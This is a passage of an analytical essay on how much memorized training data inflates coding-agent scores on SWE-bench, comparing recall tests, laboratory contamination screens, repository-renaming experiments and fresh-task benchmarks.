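The discrepancy affects which kind of memory the test has found. Liang and colleagues argue that the models have both instance recall and a bias towards the 12 SWE-bench projects, and they find the evidence for the bias more dramatic. But if knowing those projects helped a lot, it should also help with their newer issues. In the charts, models do no better on newer issues from Django and the other SWE-bench projects than on issues from pandas, PyTorch and five other popular projects. The 17-point drop is between older and newer issues in the same projects, which points to instance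 recall more than to familiarity with the projects.

This comparison shows only that models have no clear advantage on the SWE-bench projects over comparable ones. It can't detect familiarity with popular projects in general, since pandas is as public as Django. The function test results are slightly more compatible with an advantage on the SWE-bench projects. Averaged over the eight models that took the test, overlap falls from 16.8% on Verified to 9.9% on newer issues and 8.1% on other projects, so most of the drop is again between old and new issues.

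Because the sets are small, a model that scores 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way on the 217 newer issues and about 15 points on the 39 refactoring tasks. The newer issues could therefore be up to 9 points easier or harder than issues from other projects without the test showing it. The 17-point gap between Verified and the newer issues is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

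Differences in difficulty are a bigger worry. The refactoring instructions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for a Verified issue, so they gave the models far less information. The C# tasks are similar to Verified's in issue length and repository size, but they use a different language with different conventions for naming and arranging files. The largest drop the paper reports, 47 points from Verified to C#, is therefore weak evidence of memorization. The paper compares repository size and issue length for these three sets, but not for the newer issues or the other popular projects, which matter most to the argument.

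Two other results suggest that difficulty doesn't explain everything. The share of issues that mention a path is about the same in Verified (27%), among the newer issues (26%) and in the other projects (26%). Models also scored about 14 points higher on the 200 tasks from outside Verified than on the newer ones, although those 200 tasks, which are similar in age to the Verified tasks, weren't chosen for clear issues as the Verified tasks partly were. Among issues without a path or import, scores on the 200 tasks are within two points of those on Verified, which gives little support to Liang and colleagues' suggestion that models know Verified better than the rest of SWE-bench.

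An issue's age might affect a model's score even if the model remembers no fixes. Old files have appeared in more public copies of a project than recent ones. Projects also move and rename files, so a model that has learnt the old layout may give a sensible answer that fails the exact match. However, most of the "newer" issues postdate SWE-bench but not necessarily every model's training data, so some models may have seen some of their fixes. In that case, the true gap between seen and unseen tasks is larger than 17 points.

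### Working out the file from the issue

Many issues include enough information to identify the file that needs fixing. The username report described earlier names the module that contains the faulty classes, and a Python module's name is its path with dots instead of slashes. A filter that looks for paths and import statements may well miss a module name in running text.

Liang and colleagues give an example from scikit-learn that is almost as easy. The issue concerns the class `RidgeClassifierCV`, and the sample code imports `linear_model`. The import identifies the folder, and the obvious guess is a file named after ridge regression. The filter would remove this issue because of the import, but someone who knows how Python projects are organized can often guess the file from a class name alone.

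The 76% figure therefore greatly overstates what o3 remembers. The model also named a correct file for 59% of the newer issues and 55% of those from other projects. The remaining gap of 17 to 21 points reflects some combination of memory of the benchmark and differences in the issues' age and difficulty.

### Memory of the code and memory of the fix

The function test is harder to pass by deduction, but a capable model could still write working functions from the information it has. The prompt gives the names of the missing functions, the issue describes what they should do, and the rest of the file may show how other code calls them. Matching the project's exact wording is much harder, and a third of all 5-grams is a lot to match by accident.

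A fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, and that text may have been public for years. High overlap with the fixed version can therefore come from memory of the project's code alone. To separate memory of the fix from memory of the surrounding code, Liang and colleagues subtracted each output's overlap with the faulty version from its overlap with the fixed one. Claude Opus 4's output on Verified overlapped more with the fixed version, by 6.2 points. On the newer issues, six of the eight models wrote code closer to the faulty version.

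That reversal is better evidence of remembered fixes than the 34.9% figure is. A model that produced the fixed version by understanding the issue should do the same for newer issues. But a model can remember a fix without having seen the benchmark. Once developers merge a fix, it usually stays in the project's later releases, so a model can learn it by training on current Django code.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. GPT-4.1 had more overlap with the C# functions (11.5%) than with those in Verified (8.3%), as did o3-mini (9.8% and 3.6%).

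The completion test comes closest to measuring pure recall, because the model isn't told what is wrong with the code or that anything is wrong. But Liang and colleagues ran it only on Verified, so there is no rate for unseen fixes to compare with 31.6%. Reproducing one passage exactly counts as a match, and some changes are single lines that a model might guess. A patch that changes many places also gives the model more chances to match.

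The results for successive Claude models are more direct evidence of whether gains reflect memory. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, accuracy in the file test rose by 13 points on Verified, 12 on the newer issues and 9 on other projects, so the improvement in locating faults mostly carried over to tasks the models were less likely to have memorized. Overlap in the function test rose by 20 points on Verified but only 8 on the newer issues, and exact completions rose from 12.1% to 31.6%. The later model had evidently memorized much more of the wording. OpenAI's models show no such trend, with 18.4% exact completions for the first GPT-4o version and 17.4% for GPT-4.1.

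Claude Opus 4's training data may include some of the newer issues, which would inflate its measured improvement on them. All ten models are also now old. According to a table in R&D World (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 88.6% on Verified by June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5 95.5%.

### OpenAI's automated questioner

OpenAI tested later models when it stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026. For each Verified task, it used GPT-5 to question another model and try to elicit details of the task. The models questioned were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in versions that answer without reasoning at length first.

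GPT-5 had the task's identifier, the issue, the gold patch and the hidden tests. Over up to 15 turns, it could change its instructions, its questions and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information had appeared, from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could have given away the answer itself, so a second judge checked the strong cases for leaks. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

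One example is `django__django-11451`, in which Django's login code queries the database even when there is no username. GPT-5.2 received the task's identifier and half a sentence from the issue. It named the file and the method, and wrote the condition that the developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`, followed by a return. The half sentence mentioned only the username, so the model did not get the password check from it.

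OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check in a different place. The method first looks for the username in its usual argument. If that is empty, it looks under whatever name the site uses instead, such as an email address. The developers put their check after this second lookup, but GPT-5.2 put it before, so its version would refuse every login that relies on it. The model had clearly seen the fix, but an agent that submitted the recalled patch unchanged might well have failed the task.

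The example for Claude Opus 4.5 is less convincing. Asked about a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, the model correctly quoted a comment and the four lines of code beneath it. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the project before the fix, and any agent working on the task could read them by opening the file. The question had also explained what the change was meant to stop. The answer shows that the model remembered Astropy's code precisely, which is repository familiarity, but it is weak evidence that the model remembered the fix. Gemini 3 Flash's answer on the username task is the strongest of the three, because the model reproduced the merged pattern and even the line numbers from the identifier alone.

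OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions in training. The examples support that, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced a strong result. It used a persistent questioner that knew the answer, which is a good way to find the worst cases but not to estimate how common they are. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

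### Human judges

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* reports rates from its recall test. Human experts divided each SWE-bench Verified issue into small pieces of information and ordered them from general to specific. A model first saw the task's identifier and a few of the general pieces, with no access to the repository, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer against the hidden reference material for correct details that the prompt had not yet supplied. They then either revealed more of the issue or asked the model for more concrete details.

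The experts sorted the results into four categories: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or symbols, recall of the logic of the repair, and recall of the patch or tests. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of recall, and more than 18% showed recall of the patch or tests.

The 18% figure is more informative than the 65% figure, which includes tasks for which a model named only the right file or function. The file test shows how often models manage that for issues outside the benchmark. Each piece of the issue that the experts reveal also makes a correct inference more likely. The experts judged only Verified tasks. Running the same procedure on fresh tasks would show how often it finds "recall" of fixes that a model could not have seen.

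Changed lines and details of hidden tests are much harder to infer. The 18% is also roughly consistent with the 12% to 32% in the completion test, although the models and methods differ. Models from 2025 and 2026 seem able to reproduce part of the actual fix for between a tenth and a third of Verified tasks, though some of those fixes will be short enough for a model to guess without remembering them.

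### The laboratories' own screens

AI companies can check whether the patches their agents submit look memorized. Anthropic describes such a check in its April 2026 system card (the testing report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tries to remove benchmark material from its training data, but it still saw signs of memorization on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks in nine programming languages).

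In the screen, a Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent's model had memorized the fix. It looks for signs like identical code where other approaches would have worked, or a distinctive comment that matches the original. It is instructed to ignore similarities that any competent solution would share. A separate rule flags patches that repeat a substantial amount of the gold patch's comments. If any attempt by any of the compared models is flagged, Anthropic drops the task for all of them.

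Anthropic tried the full range of cutoffs. At 0.7, its reference setting, the screen removes 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic presents the screened scores as curves, but subtracting 3.5 points from the unscreened lead gives the smallest lead that could remain.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Lead | Lead after screening, at least | Share that remains, at least |
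|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 9.6 | 73% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 20.9 | 86% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |

Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement, and adds that Mythos Preview made similar gains on internal benchmarks that do not appear in any training data. The evidence supports this conclusion well for memorization that leaves visible signs in the patch. Such memorization might still account for a quarter of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, but not for most of it.

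The screen is much worse at detecting memory that leaves no such mark. A model may remember which file to change, or that the developers returned early when a value was missing, and then write the fix in its own words. Anthropic is also using one of its own models to judge another, and outsiders can't check individual decisions.

The curves are weak evidence that memory did help. As Anthropic relaxes the filter and adds flagged tasks back, the older models' pass rates fall while Mythos Preview's stays roughly level, so the flagged tasks are harder than average for the older models but not for the new one. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of them. But a more capable model would also do better on hard tasks, and the curves can't distinguish between these explanations.

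*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic left flagged tasks out of its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Overlap between passing patches and gold patches

Raghavendra and colleagues ran a simpler check on their own benchmark, which has agents write tests, reorganize code and answer questions about a codebase. They used Jaccard similarity to compare the patches that passed with the gold patches. This measure divides the number of added lines the two patches share by the number of distinct added lines across both, so identical patches score 1.

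On the refactoring tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35. On the test-writing tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.08 and 0.11. The researchers argue that scores would cluster near 1 if the models were reciting the gold patch, and they take the results as a sign that the agents wrote their own solutions.

That is convincing for test writing, but the refactoring patches overlap more than Raghavendra and colleagues' description implies. They describe the patches as having a third to a half of the added lines in common. But if two patches each add 100 lines and share 68, they have 132 distinct lines between them, so their similarity is 68 ÷ 132, or about 0.51. For patches of equal length, the two averages correspond to sharing roughly half and two thirds of the lines. That much overlap could come from partial memorization, but it doesn't prove memorization,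 because refactoring often means moving existing lines to a new place, and everyone who moves them adds the same text.

The method transfers poorly to SWE-bench. These refactoring patches change more than 30 times as many lines as those in Verified, and the overlap score for a very short patch is usually close to either 0 or 1. On the username task, the two agents that used `\A` would score 0 because their only new line differs from the merged one by a character or two, while an agent that happened to write `^` would score 1. The wording of a one-line fix therefore usually can't show where it came from, though the wording of a long patch can.

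Models can also copy code in obvious ways without gaining much from it. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) had 13 models build 186 complete programs from written specifications, each based on an existing public project. They measured the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also appeared in the original. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, with the highest shares at about 98%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 never exceeded 34%.

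Yet the three models did not do much better on the tasks with heavy overlap than on the rest. The difference in resolve rate was −0.6 percentage points for Claude Fable 5, 9.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 5.3 for Claude Opus 4.8. With at most 30 such tasks per model, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overlap never exceeded 15%, still resolved 61.2% of the tasks, compared with 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.

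Recall may help more on SWE-bench than on Ding and colleagues' benchmark, although an exact copy of the original code should pass in both. A SWE-bench fix is often only a few lines long, so a model that remembers it has nearly the whole answer. The projects that Ding and colleagues used have a median of about 7,400 lines of code, and a model that reproduces most of one can still fail a hidden test because of the rest.

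### Recall that can be elicited and recall that was used

Memory raises a score only if the model has the information, recalls it while working on the task, and passes because of it. The direct tests establish only the first of these conditions. They often prompt the model with the task identifier, which an agent may never see in a normal run, and OpenAI's questioner had 15 turns to find a prompt that worked. An agent that is reading code and running tests may never produce the same text.

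Remembered text in a patch may not have affected whether the model passed. In one case in Anthropic's system card, the model worked out a solution, built it and tested it. It seemed to recall the gold patch only at the end, and its final patch contained the gold patch's exact helper functions. A memorization screen would correctly flag that task, but the model might have passed with its own version.

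Agents still fail many tasks that show signs of recall. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, GPT-5.1 resolved 44.6% of Verified when it worked as an agent on the unaltered repositories, although more than 65% of the tasks had shown signs of recall. Even if every task it resolved was among that 65%, it failed at least a fifth of all tasks despite signs of recall. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, and failed 43% of them. Agents can search the repository for the right file, which limits the benefit of already knowing it.

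How much recall can add to a score depends on how often the model would have failed without it:

largest possible gain = share of tasks recalled × share of those tasks the model would otherwise fail.

Suppose a model recalls the patch for 18% of the tasks and would otherwise fail a fifth of these. Recall then adds at most 3.6 points to its score. If it would otherwise fail three fifths, the limit is 10.8 points. The same amount of recall therefore raises a stronger model's score less, unless the tasks it remembers are also the ones it finds hardest. Counting every task with any sign of recall (65%) raises the two limits to 13 and 39 points, but most of those signs are too vague to supply a fix.

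The direct tests can also miss relevant memory, because a model that can't recite a fix on request may still recognize it when it sees the faulty function. An agent working on a task sees the full issue and the surrounding code, which are far better cues than an identifier. In the one case where OpenAI found a model using memory during a normal run, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't requested in the issue, although nobody had prompted the model to remember anything.

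## Renaming and rewriting the repository while keeping the bug

A model's memory of a project is tied to particular names, file paths and lines of code. Researchers can change all of these without changing what the program does, bug included. The same tests still check the repair, but the repository no longer matches the training data. If an agent's score then falls, the agent had been relying on whatever changed. This kind of experiment measures how many passes depend on the memorized details that recall tests detect.

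Because good names help any reader, part of a fall may come from lost information and not from lost memory.

### Four ways to disguise a repository

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* introduces SchrodingerRepo, a system that makes four kinds of change to tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

To reword the issue, one language model paraphrases and reorders the text and drops incidental details. Another checks for missing requirements and restores them, and an engineer reviews the result.

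The software renames the project's own files, modules, classes, functions and variables, but not Python's built-in names or those of outside libraries. It splits each name into parts and replaces each part the same way everywhere. For example, Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a set of database records, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` becomes `Ledger` in other names too.

The files on disk keep their real names, and a translator converts between those and the new names. When the agent opens a file or gets an error message, the translator replaces the real names with the new ones before the agent reads the text. When the agent runs a command or makes an edit, the translator turns the new names back into the real ones, so the project's tests run as before. The translator converts back only names that have already come up in the run, to avoid altering unrelated words.

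SchrodingerRepo also reorders functions and classes within a file, and methods within a class. Some definitions have to come after others, such as a class that builds on another class, so the software works out these dependencies and picks a random order that satisfies them. Finally, an AI agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, including the bug.

After reordering or rewriting the code, the researchers ran the project's tests. They kept a version only if all the pass-to-pass tests still passed and all the fail-to-pass tests still failed, which meant the bug was still there. Reviewers also inspected 100 randomly chosen tasks for each kind of change. To save computing time, the researchers reordered and rewrote only the files that the gold patch changes, but they renamed across the whole repository.

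### How far the scores fell

The researchers ran four models in mini-SWE-agent on three randomly disguised versions of each task and averaged the results. The figures for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite cover only the 300 most leaked tasks.

| Model | Original | All four changes | Share of score that survives | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% | 11 → 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% | 20 → 33 |
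| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% | 51 → 92 |

After the repository is renamed and rewritten, each score is still between three quarters and nine tenths of the original. Gemini's score fell the most, which would fit with memory mattering most on the leaked tasks. But Gemini was not run on the other 200 tasks, so it is unclear whether the leakage or the model explains its larger drop.

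The researchers also tested each change separately on the other three models.

| Change in resolve rate, in points | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Renamed paths and symbols | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Reordered definitions | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code near the bug | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four together | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

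Renaming causes most of the drop in scores. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, renaming alone lowers the score as much as all four changes together. Reordering and rewriting might have lowered scores more if they had covered the whole repository, but they did cover the code the agent has to repair. A model that reproduced a memorized patch line by line should have had trouble when those lines looked different, and the drops of one to three points suggest that few passes depended on reproducing patches this way.

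GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash used more than 80% of their additional actions to explore the repository by listing folders, searching, reading and running small experiments. The rest went into editing and testing. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash more often ran pieces of code to see what they did. DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept most of its score but took more than twice as many actions, so familiarity helps partly by making agents faster.

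The task `django__django-11999` illustrates the extra work. When a field has a fixed list of choices, Django adds a method that returns the readable label, `get_FOO_display()`, where FOO is the field's name. According to the issue, Django overwrites the developer's own version of this method. With the original names, the agent listed the repository and went straight to `django/db/models/` to search for `get_.*_display`. In one of the two files returned, the agent saw that Django always installs its own method, and added a check for an existing one. The run took 37 actions.

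In the disguised repository, the method is called `render_FOO_label` and the folder is `storage_engine/object_models/`. The agent listed all the Python files and searched the source code and tests before it opened the right file. It then read the surrounding code, more tests and configuration files, and built a small reproduction of the bug. It reached the same patch after 217 actions. In the original search, the method name came from the issue, but the agent probably chose the folder because it knew how Django is laid out.

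The study stopped every run at 250 actions, and this one came fairly close to that limit. Some of the lost passes may be runs that reached it, at least for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini, which averaged more than 90 actions on disguised tasks.

### The same disguise on tasks the model had not seen

If the disguise only removes familiarity, it should do little harm on tasks the model doesn't already know. The researchers tested this on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a source of recent issues, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 17.27% of them with the original repositories and the same share with the disguised ones. The researchers conclude that the disguise doesn't make the tasks harder to solve.

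The unchanged score is weak support for that. The model solved 19 tasks, and a relative fall of 24%, as GPT-5.4-mini had on Verified, would have meant losing only four or five of them. Results also vary between runs. If ten of the 110 tasks changed outcome by chance, the total could easily shift by up to six, so a real loss of four or five could go unnoticed. The tasks were also much harder for this model than those in Verified, and the few it solved may have been ones where the issue clearly identified the fault, so names mattered less. No other model was given this test.

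The number of actions is better evidence because it covers every task, not only the 19 that the model solved. On Verified, the disguise raised GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% and its input by 255%. On the fresh tasks, the increases were only 8% and 22%. If the new names had made any codebase hard to follow, the agent should have needed much more exploration on the fresh tasks too. Most of these runs failed, and a failing run may take about as many steps whatever the names are, but the difference is large.

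A larger set of fresh tasks would also reveal faults in the translator. For example, a fix may require a new function that the hidden tests call by name. An agent that has read only the disguised code may build that name from the new vocabulary, and the translator might fail to translate it. The fix would then fail for a reason unrelated to memory.

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for Java in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*. They gave seven models a faulty function, one failing test and its error output, and asked for a repair ten times per bug. They then repeated this after replacing names in the code with synonyms and rewriting loops and conditions. On Defects4J, an old and widely used collection of bugs, every model's success rate fell, by 4 points for GPT-4o and up to 16 for Llama 3.1. On GitBug-Java,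 whose bugs date from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 68.1% to 68.4% and GPT-4o from 50.6% to 52.4%, though GPT-4o-mini fell from 55.3% to 46.7%.

This fits the idea that models lose most on code they know, but the newer sample is again small, with 15 to 37 bugs per model. The models may also have seen some of this code, because the bugs date from just before their training cutoffs. De Koning and colleagues also counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in its ten original attempts. A model that fixed a bug once by luck will probably do worse on it the next time, even on unchanged code, so this rule exaggerates the falls. The effect should be small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded in 77% of its attempts on the Defects4J bugs it could fix, and large for StarCoder2, which succeeded in 14%.

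A second check for familiarity used the negative log-likelihood of each file under the four open models. This is low when a model can easily predict the text, perhaps because the text was in its training data. In all four, success fell most on the most predictable fifth of the bugs. In three of the four, the drop also grew again on the least predictable code, which memory can't explain. Those three models seem to fail easily when unfamiliar code is changed.

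### What a name tells a newcomer

`QuerySet` means something to a programmer who has never used Django, because databases have queries and a set is a collection, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software. Not all of SchrodingerRepo's names are that bad. In the example above, `storage_engine` is a fair substitute for `db`, and `render_FOO_label` means roughly the same as `get_FOO_display`. But the base class file `base.py` became `anchor.py`, which gives little hint of what the file contains. The fall in the score therefore reflects some loss of meaning in the names as well as the loss of familiarity.

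People also work more slowly without meaningful names. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short functions. Students got 40.5% right with the original variable names, 38.7% with meaningless ones and 38.0% with misleading ones. With about 120 answers per version, differences this small could be chance. The effect on time was clearer, with students taking 140 seconds on the original code and about 200 on every disguised version. A newcomer to a renamed Django would presumably also need longer, so not all of the agents' extra exploration is a sign that they had relied on memory.

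Misleading names may hurt models more than meaningless ones. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave small language models the same functions with different names. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 63.8% on the original code, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3, another small reasoning model, scored about the same with meaningless names but fell from 45.0% to 34.2% with misleading ones. Larger models can also be misled. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obfuscated code.

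Terms from an unrelated field, as in `LedgerSuite`, have a less consistent effect. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced names with medical terms and asked four larger models to predict the code's output. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 4.4 points on 37 classes written in the style of ordinary software. It fell by 0.7 to 16.3 points on 96 solutions to programming puzzles, although names in such puzzles are often single letters that carry little meaning.

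The same paper found direct evidence that names can trigger recall of memorized outputs. The researchers gave the models new inputs for the old programs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. On the puzzle solutions, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, five times with look-alike names such as strings of ones, and twice with misleading names. So renaming prevents some recall, as intended in SchrodingerRepo, but it also removes the meaning the names carried.

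Renaming with synonyms can separate the effect of losing a name's meaning from the effect of losing a match with what the model has memorized, because synonyms keep the meaning but remove the match. In De Koning and colleagues' Java experiment, synonyms rarely hurt models other than Gemma 2 unless the code's structure also changed. Lost meaning may therefore cause much of the performance drop in SchrodingerRepo. But the models in the Java experiment were given the faulty function, whereas the agents in SchrodingerRepo had to find it, and their extra exploration suggests that familiar names help most with finding code. Running SchrodingerRepo with synonyms only would show which explanation is right.

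Researchers could also look at the names an agent writes. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) renames up to 19 pairs of symbols in a library and sorts the agent's use of each into four groups: only the new name, only the old one, both, or a name the agent made up. An agent that writes `QuerySet` in a repository where it has only read `LedgerSuite` must have got the old name from memory. An agent that has merely lost useful information would search longer or guess, but wouldn't produce the old name.

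### Issues as developers would type them

Rewording the issue made almost no difference in SchrodingerRepo. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) changed the issue much more, to match what developers type into coding agents. Of 718 real requests, 88% gave only the problem, sometimes with an incidental detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They had GPT-5.4 sort the content of 381 issues into categories, such as the observed failure, the steps to reproduce it and the desired behaviour, so that they could remove one category at a time and rewrite the rest in a casual style.

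With these short requests, the resolve rates of all seven models fell, by 6.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.1% to 36.7%. The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points).

The casual style did not explain the drop in scores. When Kim and colleagues changed only the style and kept all the information, the average change across four models was zero for bug fixes and −1.8 points for feature requests, and none of the individual changes was statistically significant. For bug fixes, leaving out the desired behaviour lowered scores by 8.0 points, while leaving out the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and other extra details lowered them by 1.8 points in total.

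Both results count against a simple form of instance recall, in which a model recognizes an issue's text and produces the matching fix. Such a model should do worse when the wording changes, and its performance should hardly depend on whether the issue explains what the program ought to do. The test is incomplete because the rewritten requests keep code, error messages and file paths, which may be better cues than the surrounding sentences. Given only the observed failure, the four models still fixed 45% to 48% of the bugs. They may have inferred the right behaviour from the code or remembered it.

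### Larger and smaller falls in other experiments

In *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the average score of eight models on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, a larger drop than in SchrodingerRepo, but the changes to the repositories were of a different kind. *RepoMirage* replaced direct imports with chains of four intermediate files, which the agent has to follow to find out where a component comes from. It also renamed the file with the bug, surrounded it with decoys that look almost the same, and moved constants out of the code into separate data files. The program behaves as before, but anyone would find it harder to work on, including a maintainer, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the models rely on memory.

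Changing the repository does show how much the agents depend on a clear layout. On the original tasks, GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the cases it resolved. After the changes, agents opened 13 files on average, up from about 5. Li and colleagues also gave models a separate set of tasks about the altered structure, such as repairing a broken chain of imports. GPT-5 solved only 11% of the import tasks unaided because it lacked an overview of the code. With a short description of how the repository was arranged, it solved 82%.

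At the other extreme, *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports very small losses. Averaged over four models, mini-SWE-agent lost 1.25 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.88 on SWE-bench Pro when it worked on variants with the same behaviour. OpenCode, another scaffold, lost 1.65 and 3.65 points. The researchers ran each condition 20 times, and the change was large enough to rule out chance in only 14 of 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold. A few tasks account for much of the loss. For example, mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus lost 6.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, about two thirds of them on three tasks.

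These models were stronger than those in SchrodingerRepo, and mini-SWE-agent resolved 89% of the unaltered runs on Verified. Within SchrodingerRepo, the highest-scoring model also kept the largest share of its score. A capable agent can apparently make up for an unfamiliar repository by exploring it. The two experiments made different changes, so their results don't prove this, but it would be a mistake to assume that the best models of late 2026 lose a quarter of their score when someone renames the repository.

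### Gains between models after the changes

The drops above can explain a rise in scores only if they are larger for newer models. None of these experiments was designed to measure that, but some of their results can be used in the calculation from the first section, with renaming or restructuring as the only strict condition.

In SchrodingerRepo, GPT-5.1 resolved 44.6% of the original tasks and the newer DeepSeek-v4-Flash resolved 72.8%, a gain of 28.2 points. On the disguised tasks, they resolved 36.2% and 66.8%, a gain of 30.6 points, or 109% of the gain on the originals. In RepoMirage, which allows a comparison within one company, GPT-5 scored 26.6 points higher than GPT-4.1 on the original repositories and 30.8 points higher on the altered ones, or 116% of the gain on the originals.

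In both cases the newer model was ahead by at least as much after the familiar features were removed, which is hard to explain if the gain came from remembering those features. But the models in the first pair differ in developer and design as well as age, and the changes in RepoMirage reward tracing code through many files, where GPT-5 may have improved most. Small leads are less reliable. GPT-5.4-mini led GPT-5.1 by 2.2 points on the original tasks but trailed it by 0.6 on the disguised ones. Neither calculation covers the most recent gains, from about 80% to 97%.

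### Whether familiarity counts as skill

Even if researchers could measure exactly how much familiarity adds to a score, they would disagree about whether to subtract it. Liang and colleagues treat scores that are unusually high on one benchmark compared with similar ones as a sign of contamination "rather than genuine coding ability". OpenAI gave contamination as a reason to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) raises the practical concern that people will choose agents for the model inside them and overlook better-designed agents.

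The case for counting familiarity is that human experts rely on it too. Nguyen and colleagues describe how experienced programmers use familiar names and structures, which psychologists of programming call beacons, to understand code without reading every line. Nobody calls it cheating when a Django maintainer opens the right file at once. An agent that does the same saves its user time and money, and in the display method example it saved 180 actions.

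This second view is right for a team that works on Django or scikit-learn, and a score on the renamed repository would understate how useful the agent is to that team. But the team will be fixing new bugs, so the agent's memory of old fixes won't help. The team should look at results on new issues in those same projects, with the original names.

For a company with private code, the case that worries Brand and Denain, a renamed score is by contrast a better guide. It may still be too high, since a renamed Django is still an orderly project with good tests. Agents can also gain some of the benefits of familiarity in other ways. When Li and colleagues had agents summarize the repository's structure before attempting the task, all four models they tested did better on the altered repositories.

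Familiarity does little harm to a comparison of two scaffolds that run the same model, because both start with the same knowledge. The worry about choosing the wrong agent applies when the models differ.

People who track AI progress need a score that excludes the benefit of familiarity with a repository. OpenAI built Verified partly for its Preparedness Framework, under which it monitors potentially dangerous capabilities, and for that it needs to know what a model can do in any codebase. The ordinary score is too high for this purpose, and a score with misleading names like `LedgerSuite` is probably too low, because real codebases seldom have such names. The choice between the two scores matters less for DeepSeek-v4-Flash (72.8% and 66.8%) than for GPT-5.4-mini (46.8% and 35.6%).

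## Scores on new and private code

Besides using renaming to disguise tasks that a model may have seen, researchers can test it on tasks that it can't have seen. They can use issues reported after the model's training ended, unpublished code, or new tasks written by engineers. Each option removes different advantages.

| Source of tasks | Instance recall | Repository familiarity | Answer lookup |
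|---|---|---|---|
| New issues in public projects | Ruled out | Possible | Possible, because the fix is public by the time of the run |
| Private repositories | Ruled out | Ruled out, apart from common libraries and conventions | Possible only in the repository's own history |
| New changes written for public projects | Ruled out | Possible | No published fix to find |

### Issues newer than the training data

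SWE-rebench, the source of the 110 fresh tasks in the renaming experiment, keeps collecting recent issues and fixes from public Python projects. SWE-bench-Live also keeps adding new issues. SWE-rebench runs most models five times per task in its own scaffold. Its February 2026 leaderboard covers 57 tasks from 46 repositories and marks any model released after some of the tasks (SWE-rebench, 2026).

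A new issue can still come from an old project. In November 2025, one of the two tasks that models solved least often on SWE-rebench was from SymPy, a mathematics library that also supplies tasks to SWE-bench. No model could have memorised that fix, but familiarity with SymPy's layout would still have helped a model find the relevant code.

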